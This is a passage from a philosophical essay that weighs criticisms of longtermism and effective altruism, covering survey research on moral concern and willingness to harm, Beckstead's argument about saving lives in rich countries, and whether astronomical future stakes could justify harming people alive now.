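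Effective altruists have replied that nothing in principle stops them from assessing social movements or using the qualitative methods of sociologists. Crary answers that their abstract standpoint "disqualifies" anyone who adopts it from seeing systematic injustice. This seems to me too strong. In the case of the hospital algorithm, an abstract measure, past spending, did hide the injustice. But researchers also used quantitative methods to discover it, by comparing Black and white patients with the same score from the algorithm and finding that the Black patients were sicker.

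Crary is more convincing about what a count leaves out. The comparison of scores showed that something was wrong, but learning why hospitals spent less on Black patients requires studying history and institutions. A welfare calculation also doesn't account for debts by itself, though a longtermist can add them as a further moral consideration. If a government took a people's land, it owes something to that people in particular, even if the money would produce more wellbeing somewhere else.

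The best argument for impartial counting is that donors who follow their sympathies mostly help people and animals near them. According to Kahane and colleagues, people in Britain give a median of £168 a year to charity, and none of the four most popular causes (children, medical research, animals and hospices) is focused on the developing world. Giving a child in Malawi the same weight as a child in Leeds corrects for this bias towards those nearby, and helps people who have no power to demand equal treatment. Kahane and colleagues also point out that utilitarians were leading figures in the fights against racism and sexism.

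So impartial counting keeps distant and powerless people from being overlooked in favour of those nearer to us, but it doesn't protect them when their interests conflict with those of a larger group, and longtermists can always point to a larger group.

### Do people with longtermist beliefs care less about the living?

Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024), in *Caring for present and future generations alike*, tested this question in six studies with 4,032 participants. Nearly all came from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and the researchers did not seek out self-described longtermists. Participants responded to seven statements about influencing and protecting the future on a scale from 0 to 100, once for each of four periods between 1,000 and 1,000,000 years ahead. The researchers counted anyone who averaged at least 75 for the nearest period, and no less for the later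 ones, as a longtermist. About a quarter of participants met this threshold. I will call them high scorers, since most had probably never heard of the longtermist movement.

The main outcome was the Moral Expansiveness Scale. In its full version, people place 30 entities, such as relatives, foreigners and trees, in circles of moral concern scored from 0 (outside the moral boundary) to 3 (the inner circle). The table gives the difference between high scorers and everyone else in standard deviations, a measure called Cohen's *d*. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

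| Study | Participants | High scorers | Regard for present entities overall (*d*) | Regard for outgroups (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 693 | 154 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 682 | 160 | 0.31 | not reported separately |
| 3a | 521 | 152 | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.13 (not significant) |
| 3b | 1,166 | 302 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 770 | 161 | 0.40 | not reported separately |

High scorers showed more concern than other participants for present people and other present entities in every study, though in Study 3a the gap was small enough to be chance. When the studies were pooled with a reanalysis of older data from 200 people, the gap was a modest 0.37 standard deviations for the present and 0.77 for the future. If concern scores follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen high scorer would show more concern for the present than a randomly chosen other participant about 60 times in 100, compared with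 50 if the groups did not differ.

Only Study 3a measured dehumanisation directly, with the Ascent scale. High scorers rated three outgroups at an average of 86 out of 100, while everyone else rated them at 80 (*d* = 0.27). High scorers were also slightly more willing to attribute minds to outgroups, for instance by agreeing that a homeless person can think about abstract ideas. The larger replication, Study 3b, included neither measure, so the finding about dehumanisation comes from one study of 521 people.

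The choice of outgroups (Muslims, Mexican immigrants and members of the terrorist group ISIS) makes the result harder to interpret. Someone who places ISIS members low on the scale may be expressing horror at what they have done, which is very different from thinking that Muslims are a lower kind of human. An average over all three groups doesn't show which of them produced the gap. Some people may also tend to push sliders to the right, which would give them high scores on both longtermist beliefs and humanising others even if the two are unrelated.

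The bigger limitation is that participants never had to choose between groups. They could put foreigners, trees and people in the year 100,000 all in the inner circle, while the argument about longtermism is over what happens when helping one group means not helping another. Syropoulos and colleagues acknowledge this, and accept that high scorers might still favour future people if they had to trade one group off against another. In Study 1, high scorers also gave future people less moral worth than present-day outgroups, which suggests they are not longtermists in the philosophers' sense.

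In an experiment reported in the Akron Legal News, participants had to divide a fixed number of "moral concern points" among competing groups after an intervention that raised their concern for future generations. They gave future people more points by giving slightly fewer to family and friends, not by taking points from marginalised groups. Critics would predict the opposite, although dividing points in a survey is very different from allocating a foundation's budget.

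### Impartial concern and willingness to harm

None of this shows whether people with such beliefs would harm someone for the greater good. Kahane and colleagues built the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to separate the two sides of utilitarian thinking. Five statements measure impartial beneficence, for instance that we should care equally about everyone on the planet. The other four measure instrumental harm. One is that torturing an innocent person is permissible if necessary to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds. Another is that political oppression "for a short, limited period" is right if nothing else will secure people's wellbeing.

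Among ordinary people, impartial beneficence and acceptance of instrumental harm hardly go together. Their correlation was 0.04 in one sample and 0.14 in a second sample of 282, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Empathy correlated positively with impartial beneficence (0.33) and negatively with acceptance of instrumental harm (−0.16). People who accepted instrumental harm also scored higher on a measure of psychopathic traits and cared less about protecting the environment for future people. So ordinary people who worry about future generations are, if anything, less willing to sacrifice anyone for them.

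Among 81 people working in moral philosophy, however, the correlation between impartial beneficence and instrumental harm was 0.75. Just over half of them were graduate students. The figure is probably somewhat inflated, because Kahane and colleagues recruited from utilitarian-leaning and anti-utilitarian institutions, and sampling from both ends of a range raises a correlation. But it makes sense that people who have studied utilitarianism would accept or reject it as a whole. The utilitarian-leaning institutions included the Centre for Effective Altruism and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, so this sample is closer to the people critics have in mind than any Prolific sample.

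*Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared 119 self-identified effective altruists with 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger and 176 similar members of the public. The effective altruists showed more moral concern than the public for stigmatised people, outgroups and even villains, and less for their own friends and family. This is direct evidence against the claim that effective altruists hold stigmatised people and outgroups in contempt.

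The effective altruists also accepted instrumental harm much more readily, by 0.96 of a standard deviation compared with the public and 1.18 compared with the organ donors. Both differences are large, and far larger than the difference in regard for outgroups among Prolific's high scorers. Law and colleagues call the result striking because such harm is explicitly rejected in the movement's founding texts. They had not predicted it and describe the analysis as exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated. Effective altruists are also not all longtermists. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025) treat effective altruism as a related but distinct ethical belief when validating a measure of longtermist beliefs.

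The organ donors show that people can have impartial concern for others without being willing to harm some to help others. In *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists*, each extra point of impartial beneficence raised the odds that a person was a donor rather than a comparison subject by 65 per cent, while acceptance of instrumental harm made no difference.

The results on effective altruists make it less likely that people in the movement deny the equal worth of outsiders, but more likely that some would use people as means. However, questionnaire answers about a ticking bomb are a poor guide to what people would do. The four statements also give no details about who would be harmed, so they cannot show whether effective altruists would be more willing to sacrifice a poor person than a rich one.

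## Whether saving lives in rich countries counts for more

Critics who think longtermists put rich people first usually quote a few sentences from Beckstead's (2013) doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. Beckstead wrote that he now found it more plausible that, "other things being equal", saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country. He reasoned that richer countries have much more innovation and more productive workers, so saving a life there may do more for later generations.

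### The argument around the passage

Beckstead calls these later benefits ripple effects. Suppose a doctor cures a child's blindness. The obvious benefit is that the child can see, but he may also earn more as an adult, his parents will have more free time, and his school can spend less on teaching him. Each of these changes affects other people, who affect others in turn. In a growing economy, such effects might compound until they far exceed the original benefit to the child.

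Beckstead's passage about rich countries comes from a discussion of what would follow if the best ways to improve the far future were broad, such as better education, rather than targeted, such as deflecting asteroids. It would then matter a great deal which good works have the largest ripple effects. His first example was factory farming. He believed that reducing the suffering of farm animals does very little for the far future, so he had come to see it as relatively less important than before. His second example was saving lives in rich countries compared with poor ones.

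He qualified all this heavily, mostly on other pages. He used "important" to mean only having good or bad consequences for the world, and he set aside questions of justice and special obligations. He was not very confident in his main thesis. He also wrote that no one knows how much, or how positively, the ripple effects of ordinary actions influence the far future.

Sixty pages later he returned to the comparison and said it "wouldn't normally get much weight" in decisions about whom to save. He seems to have meant that people usually overlook the point, not that he was retreating from it, because he was giving an example of how his view might change our priorities.

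His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Saving a life has value in itself, the same in every country, and further value through its long-run effects.
2. The long-run effects are better when the person lives in a richer and more innovative country.
3. If two rescues are otherwise alike, the one with the greater total value does more good.
4. So, other things being equal, saving a life in a rich country does more good.

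The conclusion follows, and the third premise is close to a definition of "more good". That leaves the first two.

### Is a life worth the same everywhere?

Some people who count everyone's welfare equally would reject the first premise. *Valuing lives instrumentally leads to uncomfortable conclusions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an argument for Beckstead's conclusion that doesn't depend on ripple effects. If we should judge outcomes by total welfare, and people in poor countries have harder lives, then saving a rich person's life adds more welfare. The author finds this disturbing and notes that the same reasoning would favour able-bodied people over disabled people.

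People in poor countries will pay less to reduce their risk of dying, which is a common but bad piece of evidence that saving lives in rich countries counts for more. As the post points out, they may pay less simply because each dollar matters more to them, not because their lives are worth less to them. We also can't learn much about the people donors save by comparing whole countries. Malaria mostly kills young children, who lose far more years of life than a typical hospital patient in a rich country. Someone who counts years of life might therefore think that saving the child in the poor country has more value in itself.

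### Are the ripple effects better in rich countries?

The second premise is weaker. Workers in rich countries do produce far more on average, but that average doesn't measure the effect of saving one person, since many of the people doctors save in rich countries have already retired.

Population growth also matters. Suppose women in a poor country have four surviving children on average and women in a rich country have 1.6. If those rates lasted, saving one child would add 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 people three generations later in the poor country, and 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about half a person, in the rich one. The real gap would be smaller, because birth rates fall as countries develop and parents who lose a child often have another. But anyone who worries, as MacAskill does, that shrinking populations will produce too few researchers has a reason to care about countries where birth rates are still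 high.

Low output also partly reflects a lack of opportunity. Srinivasa Ramanujan was a clerk in Madras when he wrote to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy in 1913, and mathematics would have lost a great deal if Hardy had ignored the letter. This supports Beckstead up to a point, since a gifted child saved by a bed net may still never reach secondary school. But it suggests that a donor who cares about ripple effects should pay for the child's schooling rather than move the money to a rich country. Brennan similarly argues that humanity would be better able to face future dangers if more people were well-fed, well-educated and free of malaria.

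Much of people's productivity depends on where they live. If a nurse moves from Malawi to London, her output rises at once, and by this measure saving her life becomes more important, even though she is the same person with the same skills.

Larger effects are also not always better. Innovation produced nuclear weapons as well as vaccines, and most of the existential risks that worry longtermists come from technology that rich countries are developing. Rich people also use more resources. One participant in the discussion of the forum post put consumption per person in Luxembourg at 15 times that in Gambia, and argued that if the planet is near its limits, saving lives in poor countries counts for more.

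Beckstead recognised the problem when he made a rough calculation of the benefit of getting through a dangerous century one year faster. He supposed a 1 per cent chance of war between major nuclear powers, a 1 per cent chance that it would become a major nuclear war, and a 1 per cent chance that this would cause extinction. If moving faster cut the risk of war by a hundredth, it would cut the risk of extinction by 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 100 million. He put humanity's expected future at 10 billion years or more, so the gain would be 100 expected years of civilisation. He then said he was open to someone else making a similar calculation and finding a loss of 100 years.

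If faster progress could be good or bad, so could the extra ripple effect of saving a productive worker. The second premise is plausible if it means only that people in rich countries have larger effects on the world's economy. But Beckstead needs it to mean that they have better effects on the far future, and no one has shown that.

### An old injustice as a reason for a new one

Torres's best-known attack on the passage appeared in Current Affairs. Torres objected that many countries are poor because richer ones colonised, exploited and polluted them. Beckstead's reasoning then turns the damage colonisers did into a reason to save the colonisers' descendants first.

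If a thief steals a fisherman's boat and years later both men are drowning, a rescuer who can reach only one might pick the thief because he has a boat and can feed the village. She may be right that he can feed it, but she has left out what he owes the fisherman, and her choice makes the effects of the theft permanent. If donors chose between countries in the same way, the gap between rich and poor would widen, and the same reasoning would favour the rich even more strongly the next time.

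Beckstead can reply that he set justice aside and was asking only what would have the best consequences. This is a fair defence of a dissertation. But anyone using his conclusion to decide whom to help also has to consider justice, and he doesn't mention it in the passage.

### What the cost of saving a life does to the ranking

"Other things being equal" excludes the biggest practical difference between the two rescues, their cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each life has a value of 1 in itself and that the ripple effects of saving it add 0.5 in the rich country and 0.1 in the poor one. Suppose also that saving a life costs $5 million in the rich country and $5,000 in the poor one.

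Saving one person is worth 1.5 in total in the rich country and 1.1 in the poor country, so Beckstead's ranking holds when comparing one life with another. But the $5 million it takes to save one person in the rich country would save 1,000 people in the poor country, with a total value of 1,100. Each dollar spent saving lives in the poor country therefore does about 730 times as much good (1,100 ÷ 1.5).

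| Assumptions | Value of rich-country rescue | Value of poor-country rescue | Good per dollar in the poor country, as a multiple of the rich country |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.5 | 1.1 | 733 |
| Rich-country cost falls to $500,000 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 73 |
| Both ripple effects a million times larger | 500,001 | 100,001 | 200 |
| Rich-country ripple effect rises from 0.5 to 1,099 | 1,100 | 1.1 | 1 (a tie) |
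| Both rescues cost $5,000 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.73 |

If saving a life in a rich country costs 1,000 times as much as saving one in a poor country, it has to do more than 1,000 times as much good to be the better use of money. Giving the future more weight doesn't achieve this if it multiplies the ripple effects of both rescues equally, as the third row shows. The ripple effects of the rich-country rescue would have to be more than 1,000 times as large. If ripple effects were proportional to income, saving a life in a country 100 times as rich would still do only about a tenth as much good for the same money. If only frontier research mattered, though, the difference between a country with many laboratories and one with almost none might be large enough.

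So the passage gives donors no good reason to move money from bed nets to hospitals in rich countries. Some effective altruists who disliked the passage wished Beckstead had said this in the same paragraph.

But the reply from cost doesn't apply when the costs are equal. If a charity has a fixed stock of vaccine that it can ship as cheaply to either country, then on these numbers the rich country should get the doses. Saving lives in poor countries is also so cheap partly because the world has neglected them, and many people there still lack basic protection that costs a few dollars. If donors ended that neglect, the cost advantage would shrink, and saving lives in rich countries could then rank higher unless the difference in ripple effects shrank too.

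### What Torres read into it

Torres reads Beckstead as claiming that we should care more about people in rich countries. Torres's charge over this passage was white supremacy, not eugenics. Torres used the term as the legal scholar Frances Lee Ansley does, for a whole system in which white people hold most of the power and resources, whether or not anyone in it is consciously racist. Most readers will instead associate the term with the Ku Klux Klan.

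In Ansley's sense, the charge is partly about effects. It would have some force if donors followed the ranking, because they would move help from mostly Black and Asian countries to many mostly white ones. But the ranking isn't based on race, since the same rule would put Japan ahead of Moldova. "Care more" is Torres's phrase, while Beckstead was comparing the consequences of saving a life in a rich country with those of saving one in a poor country.

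Torres also presents Hilary Greaves as endorsing the view, but the evidence is weaker. In the interview Torres quotes, she said there is "a clear place" for transferring resources to the global poor, but that longtermist thought suggests "something else may be better still". She did not say this meant saving rich people, and she much more likely meant reducing existential risk. Haydn Belfield argued more generally in *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’* that longtermists are not committed to giving money to rich people alive today.

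### Usefulness and equal worth

Defenders' main reply is that a person's usefulness to others is different from the person's worth. In *The Mere Means Objection*, Chappell (2023) imagines an emergency in which two children and a pharmacist are about to die, and three other children will die soon. There is enough medicine for either the two children or the pharmacist, but if the pharmacist lives, she can make more in time to save the other three. Chappell says we should save her because that saves four people rather than two.

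The philosopher Frances Kamm objects to choices like this because she thinks that deciding against people because they are not a useful means fails to give them equal status as ends in themselves. Chappell answers that saving the pharmacist doesn't require thinking she matters more. Refusing to save her would give too little weight to the three other children. If a machine could copy the medicine in time to save those three, most of us would use it, and saving the pharmacist as well can hardly be worse.

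This seems right, and it refutes the idea that considering usefulness always denies equal worth. In the numerical example, each life has a value of 1 in itself. To make the two totals equal, we would have to value the life in the poor country at 1.4 in itself and the life in the rich country at 1, which would deny equal worth. A participant in the forum discussion made the same point without numbers.

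But Beckstead's case is much less secure than the pharmacist's. We know who the three children are, what they need and that the pharmacist can make it, whereas a longtermist choosing between two countries can only guess about unknown people over thousands of years.

Equal worth also matters less to the result as the ripple effects grow. In the first row of the table, the rich-country rescue is worth 1.36 times as much as the other. In the third, where the future matters a million times more, it is worth 5 times as much, and the value of 1 assigned to each person for their own sake has almost no effect. In *How to neglect the long term*, a paper from the Global Priorities Institute, Wilkinson says that no life counts for more because of race, sex, nationality or the circumstances of birth. Beckstead could fully agree with this, but the person in the poor country would gain very little from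 it.

A second reply is that the same inference follows from every view on which consequences matter. This is largely true; many people who have never heard of longtermism think nurses should be vaccinated first in a pandemic. But a moral theory can count consequences without counting all of them in every decision. Nurses go first because they will treat other people in danger, a much narrower reason than their contribution to economic growth. And most people who count long-run effects don't expect them to outweigh everything else, so the inference matters more for longtermists.

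The third reply is that Beckstead did not act on the passage. *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (Muehlhauser 2013) reports that he had been director of research at Giving What We Can, an organisation whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and a summer analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell. Avital Balwit adds in *response to recent criticisms of longtermism* that he joined Giving What We Can when it dealt only with global poverty, and gave thousands of dollars to poverty charities from a student income of about $20,000 a year.

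This is good evidence about Beckstead. Torres has answered that the criticism was of an idea, not of Beckstead's conduct, and that a theory which gives a terrible answer in principle has gone wrong even if the facts happen to prevent anyone from acting on it. The strength of this reply depends on whether the answer is terrible. It isn't in the pharmacist's case, but many readers will think it is when a shipment of vaccine goes to the richer country because its people will do more for growth.

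### Ranking people by usefulness

Critics can still say that eugenicists also ranked people by their usefulness to society. In the late 1930s, Nazi propagandists printed a poster of a disabled man and claimed that he would cost the community 60,000 Reichsmarks over his lifetime.

Beckstead's comparison is not eugenic on either the narrow or the broad definition. It concerns whom to rescue, not who should be born, and it attributes differences in productivity to the countries people live in, not to their genes. But its method does resemble that of eugenics, most clearly in another passage, where Beckstead wrote that some people "are not productive members of society" and that helping them may have limited ripple effects. He added that it is often hard to know in advance who they will be. That uncertainty gives some protection to a healthy child, but much less to someone with a severe disability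 or a terminal illness, whose future output others may think they can predict.

Chappell accepts that doctors have good reasons to avoid judging patients' social value. Such judgements are unreliable and open to bias about class and status, and making them official policy would stigmatise the people who score badly. In the early 1960s, a clinic in Seattle had far too few artificial kidneys, so a committee of local citizens chose who would get one. It considered income, education, occupation and church involvement, and critics complained that it favoured people like its own members.

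Chappell concludes that the "minor instrumental benefits" of ranking patients are unlikely to outweigh these harms. But the benefits might not be minor for a longtermist who thinks ripple effects matter far more than anything else. That longtermist could still appeal to fairness, and choose by need or by lot whenever the costs are equal. Longtermism allows this, because it is a view about how much the future matters and not a complete theory of whom to rescue. But someone who thinks that only consequences matter can't accept fairness as a separate limit. To reject ranking, they would have to show that it does more harm than good in the long run, which requires the same kind of guess about ripple effects as the ranking itself.

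## Whether longtermism permits harming people now for the sake of the future

Beckstead's ranking was about whom to rescue. Critics also make the graver charge that longtermism would permit people to kill others, or leave them to die, whenever this made a vast future slightly more likely.

### The argument from astronomical stakes

The charge starts from a calculation in Bostrom's 2013 paper. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for a century, then 10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 10² = 10¹⁶ people will live in the future. Now suppose that someone reduces the risk of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁸, or one in 100 million. The expected gain is

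10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives.

That is 100 million lives, a hundred times as many as rescuing a million people today would save. Bostrom considered the figure conservative because it leaves out space settlement and simulated minds. He then included both, assumed a 1 per cent chance of a far larger future, and concluded that cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives.

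Greaves and MacAskill give a more modest version, which Torres quotes in Current Affairs. It assumes 10¹⁴ future lives, so the same one-in-100-million reduction is worth a million lives. Torres turns this into a choice between a button that saves a million living people and one that makes it very slightly more likely that 10¹⁴ unborn people will exist. Torres says Greaves and MacAskill would have to flip a coin to choose.

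All these calculations assume that humanity, if it escapes one danger, will survive for an extremely long time. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk (Part 1)*, Thorstad argues that such estimates are inflated, and he begins with the risk that accumulates over the centuries. If the chance of extinction is 1 per cent in every century, humanity can expect to last about 100 more centuries, which is 10¹¹ lives at a billion per century. Cutting this century's risk by one in 100 million is then worth 10¹¹ × 10⁻⁸ = 1,000 lives, far fewer than a million. So the argument from astronomical stakes requires the risk in future centuries to be much lower than 1 per cent.

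### "Mere ripples" and a deleted post

In 2002, Bostrom listed disasters including both world wars, smallpox, the Black Death and AIDS, then wrote that the worst catastrophes of the past were "mere ripples". He was explaining that people had learned to manage such hazards by trial and error, which nobody can do with extinction. He called the disasters tragic for the people immediately affected, but wrote that they had not significantly affected the total amount of human suffering or happiness. That is true only if the total covers so much of history that tens of millions of deaths are a small fraction of it.

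*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, criticises the way Bostrom sorts disasters. He gives genocide as an example of a "local" terminal risk, and notes that several Native American nations had suffered it. The enslavement of much of the world wouldn't count as existential either, if humanity kept its potential. The classification is consistent, but for the members of a nation that colonists wiped out, the loss was as complete as human extinction would be for everyone.

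In a later paper, Bostrom called a collapse of civilisation from which humanity could recover "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Torres fears that people who think this way will have a "moral excuse" for dismissing the next atrocity.

Calling a catastrophe a "ripple" also assumes that humanity recovers. Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden question this in a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, which Alexandrie outlines in Tremlett's *Summary thread* (2025). They divide the percentage of future lives that a catastrophe destroys by the percentage of present lives it destroys. Extinction destroys 100 per cent of both, a ratio of 1. If a pandemic kills 10 per cent of people and the population partly recovers, humanity might lose only 2 per cent of its future lives, a ratio of 0.2. But if the population stays a tenth smaller for ever, the ratio is 1, the same as for extinction.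 On Bostrom's figures, humanity would then lose 10¹⁵ future lives.

Alexandrie and Eden checked three models of how populations grow. After a pandemic that leaves buildings and machines intact, only the Malthusian model, in which people have more children when there is more land and food for each of them, clearly implies a recovery. After a disaster that destroys people, equipment and natural resources in equal proportion, none clearly implies one. Longtermists who accept this result have a strong reason of their own to prevent disasters that would leave survivors.

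Eliezer Yudkowsky made a blunter remark than any of Bostrom's. According to The Star's *The fight over a ‘dangerous’ ideology shaping AI debate*, a Twitter user asked him in March 2023 how many people could die to stop a superintelligent machine from destroying humanity. He replied that there only needed to be enough survivors "to form a viable reproductive population", because that would still leave "a chance of reaching the stars someday". He later deleted the post.

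Part of this doesn't depend on longtermism. If AI would otherwise kill everyone, it is better that some people survive than that nobody does. But Yudkowsky's stated reason was humanity's chance of reaching the stars, rather than the survivors themselves, and his answer sets almost no limit on what a government might do to stop AI. He didn't make clear whether he meant deaths that people cause or deaths that they fail to prevent. One deleted answer is weak evidence of anyone's considered view, but it does show that critics didn't invent the idea that someone might reason this way.

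### Atrocity and neglect

Torres told AFP, in an article published by The Star, that a vision of near-infinite future value becomes dangerous when combined with the belief that "the ends can justify the means". If someone is convinced that a group of people would prevent 10¹⁶ future lives, this reasoning seems to justify removing the group.

The other fear is that longtermists will neglect people alive today, which could harm them without any violence. Climate change could displace 18 million people in Bangladesh and bring unsurvivable heat to South Asia, but hardly anyone expects it to kill everyone. Torres notes that Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 from climate change and 1 in 10 from superintelligent machines. On those estimates, someone who cares only about existential risk would put most of their effort into AI.

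Bostrom gave another reason for not worrying too much about warming, which was that he expected other influences on growth to far outweigh its economic damage. World output grew by some 3,700 per cent in the twentieth century. He may be right about total world output, but the total doesn't show who gains and who loses. For example, higher incomes in Texas don't help a Bangladeshi farmer whose land is under salt water.

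### What the calculation needs before it can permit harm

Suppose a government has a plan that would cut the risk of extinction by one in 100 million, and that carrying it out would kill a million people who live on the land it needs. On Bostrom's figures, the expected gain is 100 million lives for a loss of one million. To conclude that the government may go ahead, we need four premises:

1. The value of lives adds up without limit, so enough small gains to different people can outweigh any loss to one person.
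2. Tiny probabilities count in full, so a one-in-100-million chance of saving 10¹⁶ people is worth as much as saving 100 million for certain.
3. People who may never exist count as much as people who are alive.
4. No side constraint, such as a right not to be killed, forbids the plan.

The table shows what happens to the plan when someone rejects one premise and keeps the other three. The last column shows the result if the plan would cut the risk by 1 in 100 instead, as someone who thinks AI is very likely to kill everyone might believe.

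| What changes | If the plan cuts the risk by 1 in 100 million | If the plan cuts the risk by 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Gain of 100 million lives: go ahead | Gain of 100 trillion lives: go ahead |
| Compare people one by one instead of adding | Stop | Probably stop |
| Ignore tiny probabilities | No gain: stop | Go ahead |
| Count only the 8 billion people now alive | Gain of 80 lives: stop | Gain of 80 million lives: go ahead |
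| Accept a side constraint against killing | Stop, unless the gain is large enough to override it | Stop, unless the gain is large enough to override it |

Refusing to add up different people's gains and losses has a respectable defence. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician trapped under electrical equipment at a television station during a World Cup match. Rescuing him would mean interrupting the broadcast for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thought we should do it however many millions of people are watching, because none of them has a complaint nearly as serious as his. Under the government's plan, each person on the land is certain to die, while each future person gains at most a one-in-100-million chance of a life.

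Greaves and MacAskill answer that this reasoning would also excuse people in some cases where they clearly ought to act. For example, one Briton's decision to fight in the Second World War would have made only a tiny difference to any other person's prospects, and the same is true of one person's decision to vote. Greaves and MacAskill concede in a footnote that the soldier and the voter don't have to pass up a chance to save many identified people, which weakens the comparison. Karri Heikkinen, in a working paper for the Global Priorities Institute, finds that strong longtermism conflicts with views that limit adding up benefits across people. He advises longtermists to argue against those views directly rather than try to accommodate them.

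A person can also keep adding up value but cap the total. In *Towards a Weaker Longtermism*, David Manheim (2021) proposes giving the long-term future about the same value as the short term. If the short term is worth the 8 billion lives of people now alive, present and future together are worth 16 billion, and the plan gains 160 expected lives, far fewer than the million people it would kill.

Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many people on average, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand will die. It seems at least permissible to save the thousand.

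It is hard to say which probabilities are small enough to ignore. Greaves and MacAskill cite a proof by Beckstead and Teruji Thomas that uses a long series of gambles, each slightly less likely to pay off than the one before but with a much bigger prize. Anyone who refuses the last gamble must at some point reject an enormous increase in the prize because of a tiny drop in the odds.

Greaves and MacAskill also doubt that the relevant probabilities are very small. They suggest that a billion dollars of careful spending would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. People guard against smaller risks than that when they wear helmets for a 35-mile bicycle ride, which carries a one-in-a-million risk of death. At the same ratio, however, one person's $10,000 donation would have only a one in ten billion chance of averting the catastrophe, and Greaves and MacAskill accept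 that things are less clear at that level.

Not counting merely possible people reduces the stakes most. If nobody is worse off for never having been born, extinction is bad mainly for the people it kills. But the numbers can still be astronomical. Greaves and MacAskill point to futures in which an AI permanently controls a large population. Those people would exist whether or not their lives went well, so improving their lives doesn't require creating extra people. A plan to prevent that outcome could again seem worth a million deaths.

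The first three premises concern how much good the plan does, and only the fourth concerns what people may do to achieve it. A government that cared only about people alive now could still justify killing a million people to save 80 million. The permission to harm comes from leaving out side constraints, as every purely consequentialist view does. Longtermism makes this omission more dangerous because the potential gain becomes large enough to justify almost anything.

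### The best outcome and what we ought to do

Saying that an outcome would be best is different from saying that we ought to bring it about. Thomson's surgeon would produce a better outcome by killing one patient to save five, but most people think he ought not to do it. Greaves and MacAskill accept the distinction, so they offer a second argument to get from their thesis about value to a thesis about duty:

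1. When the stakes are very high, no serious side constraints are involved and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor, we ought to choose an option that is close to the best.
2. The most important decisions people face today are like that.
3. So in those decisions we ought to choose an option that is close to the best.

If the options that are close to best overall are also close to best for the far future, then in these decisions we ought to choose an option that is close to best for the far future.

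The argument doesn't apply to the government's plan, because killing a million people violates a serious constraint and the first premise doesn't cover acts that do so. Greaves and MacAskill say explicitly that the premise allows for some acts to be always wrong, perhaps including torture. They have in mind decisions about where to give money and which career to choose. They think it slightly less clear whether the argument settles how much people should give in total, but they say that rich societies and most people in them should do a lot more for the far future.

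Their proof of the thesis about value is also narrower than it may seem, because the part about choosing close to the best sets aside options that would do net harm in the near future. But a policy that ruins some people may do no net harm if it enriches many more, so this restriction may not exclude it.

In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen asks whether strong longtermism might be true about value but false about duty. The paper's abstract gives a stronger form of the principle behind the second argument, saying that when the stakes are high, constraints "tend to be insignificant in comparison". Critics have good reason to be alarmed by that version, because it suggests that rights become unimportant if enough is at stake in the future. The version in Greaves and MacAskill's 2021 paper doesn't suggest this, because it applies only where no serious constraint is involved.

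Greaves and MacAskill discuss atrocities in a single footnote. They argue that even if the French Revolution was good in the long run because it helped to spread liberal democracy, this wouldn't justify the guillotine, for two reasons. First, it is much more plausible that a constraint is absolute, or nearly so, when it is as serious as the one against killing. Second, there is almost always another way to achieve a similar amount of good. They say France could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror.

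Both reasons are sensible, but neither comes from longtermism. The first comes from other parts of morality. The second is about history, and the people who most needed to hear it would have denied it. Robespierre, for example, defended the Terror as necessary to save the republic.

### Would a constraint hold against such large numbers?

Few philosophers who believe in rights think every right is absolute. If killing one innocent person were the only way to save a million, many would reluctantly permit it. *In Defense of Stakes Sensitivity* uses this to argue that Greaves and MacAskill's principle is extremely modest, because moderate views already allow high enough stakes to override even the most serious constraints.

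This is a problem for the defence from rights. A constraint against killing might give way once an act saves 1,000 people for every person it kills. The government's plan saves only 100 for each death, so the constraint would forbid it. But if the plan cut the risk of extinction by one in a million, the expected gain would be 10¹⁰ lives, or 10,000 for each death, and the constraint would no longer forbid it. The same is true of any fixed ratio if enough people could live in the future.

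Longtermists could make the constraint absolute and refuse to kill one person even if everyone would otherwise die. Or they could be stricter about what can override it. Greaves and MacAskill hint at this when they say that overriding a serious constraint takes more than a good expected outcome. For example, longtermists could require that the people saved already be alive and that the danger be plain to everyone. Those conditions would allow a pilot to steer a crashing plane towards a less crowded street, but forbid the government's plan. This second option seems more attractive, but longtermists have to adopt it as a separate moral commitment.

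Some longtermists appeal instead to moral uncertainty. Someone unsure whether rights are absolute might respect them in case they are. Whether this works depends on how we combine the theories. Suppose a person is 90 per cent confident that the plan is wrong and 10 per cent confident that only the number of lives matters. If they weight each theory's verdict by their confidence in it, the plan's gain is still 10 million lives, ten times the number of people it kills. Rights theories don't measure wrongness in lives, so it is unclear what to weigh against that gain. Bostrom and Ord have suggested a different method, an imaginary parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to our confidence in it. Nine-tenths of the delegates would start out opposed to the plan, however many future lives the others cited.

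The most practical reply is that people who do terrible things for the sake of a better future are usually wrong about the future. Greaves and MacAskill give an example, although they use it to make a different point. They imagine medieval longtermists, who would not have thought of promoting science and might have tried to spread Christianity by force.

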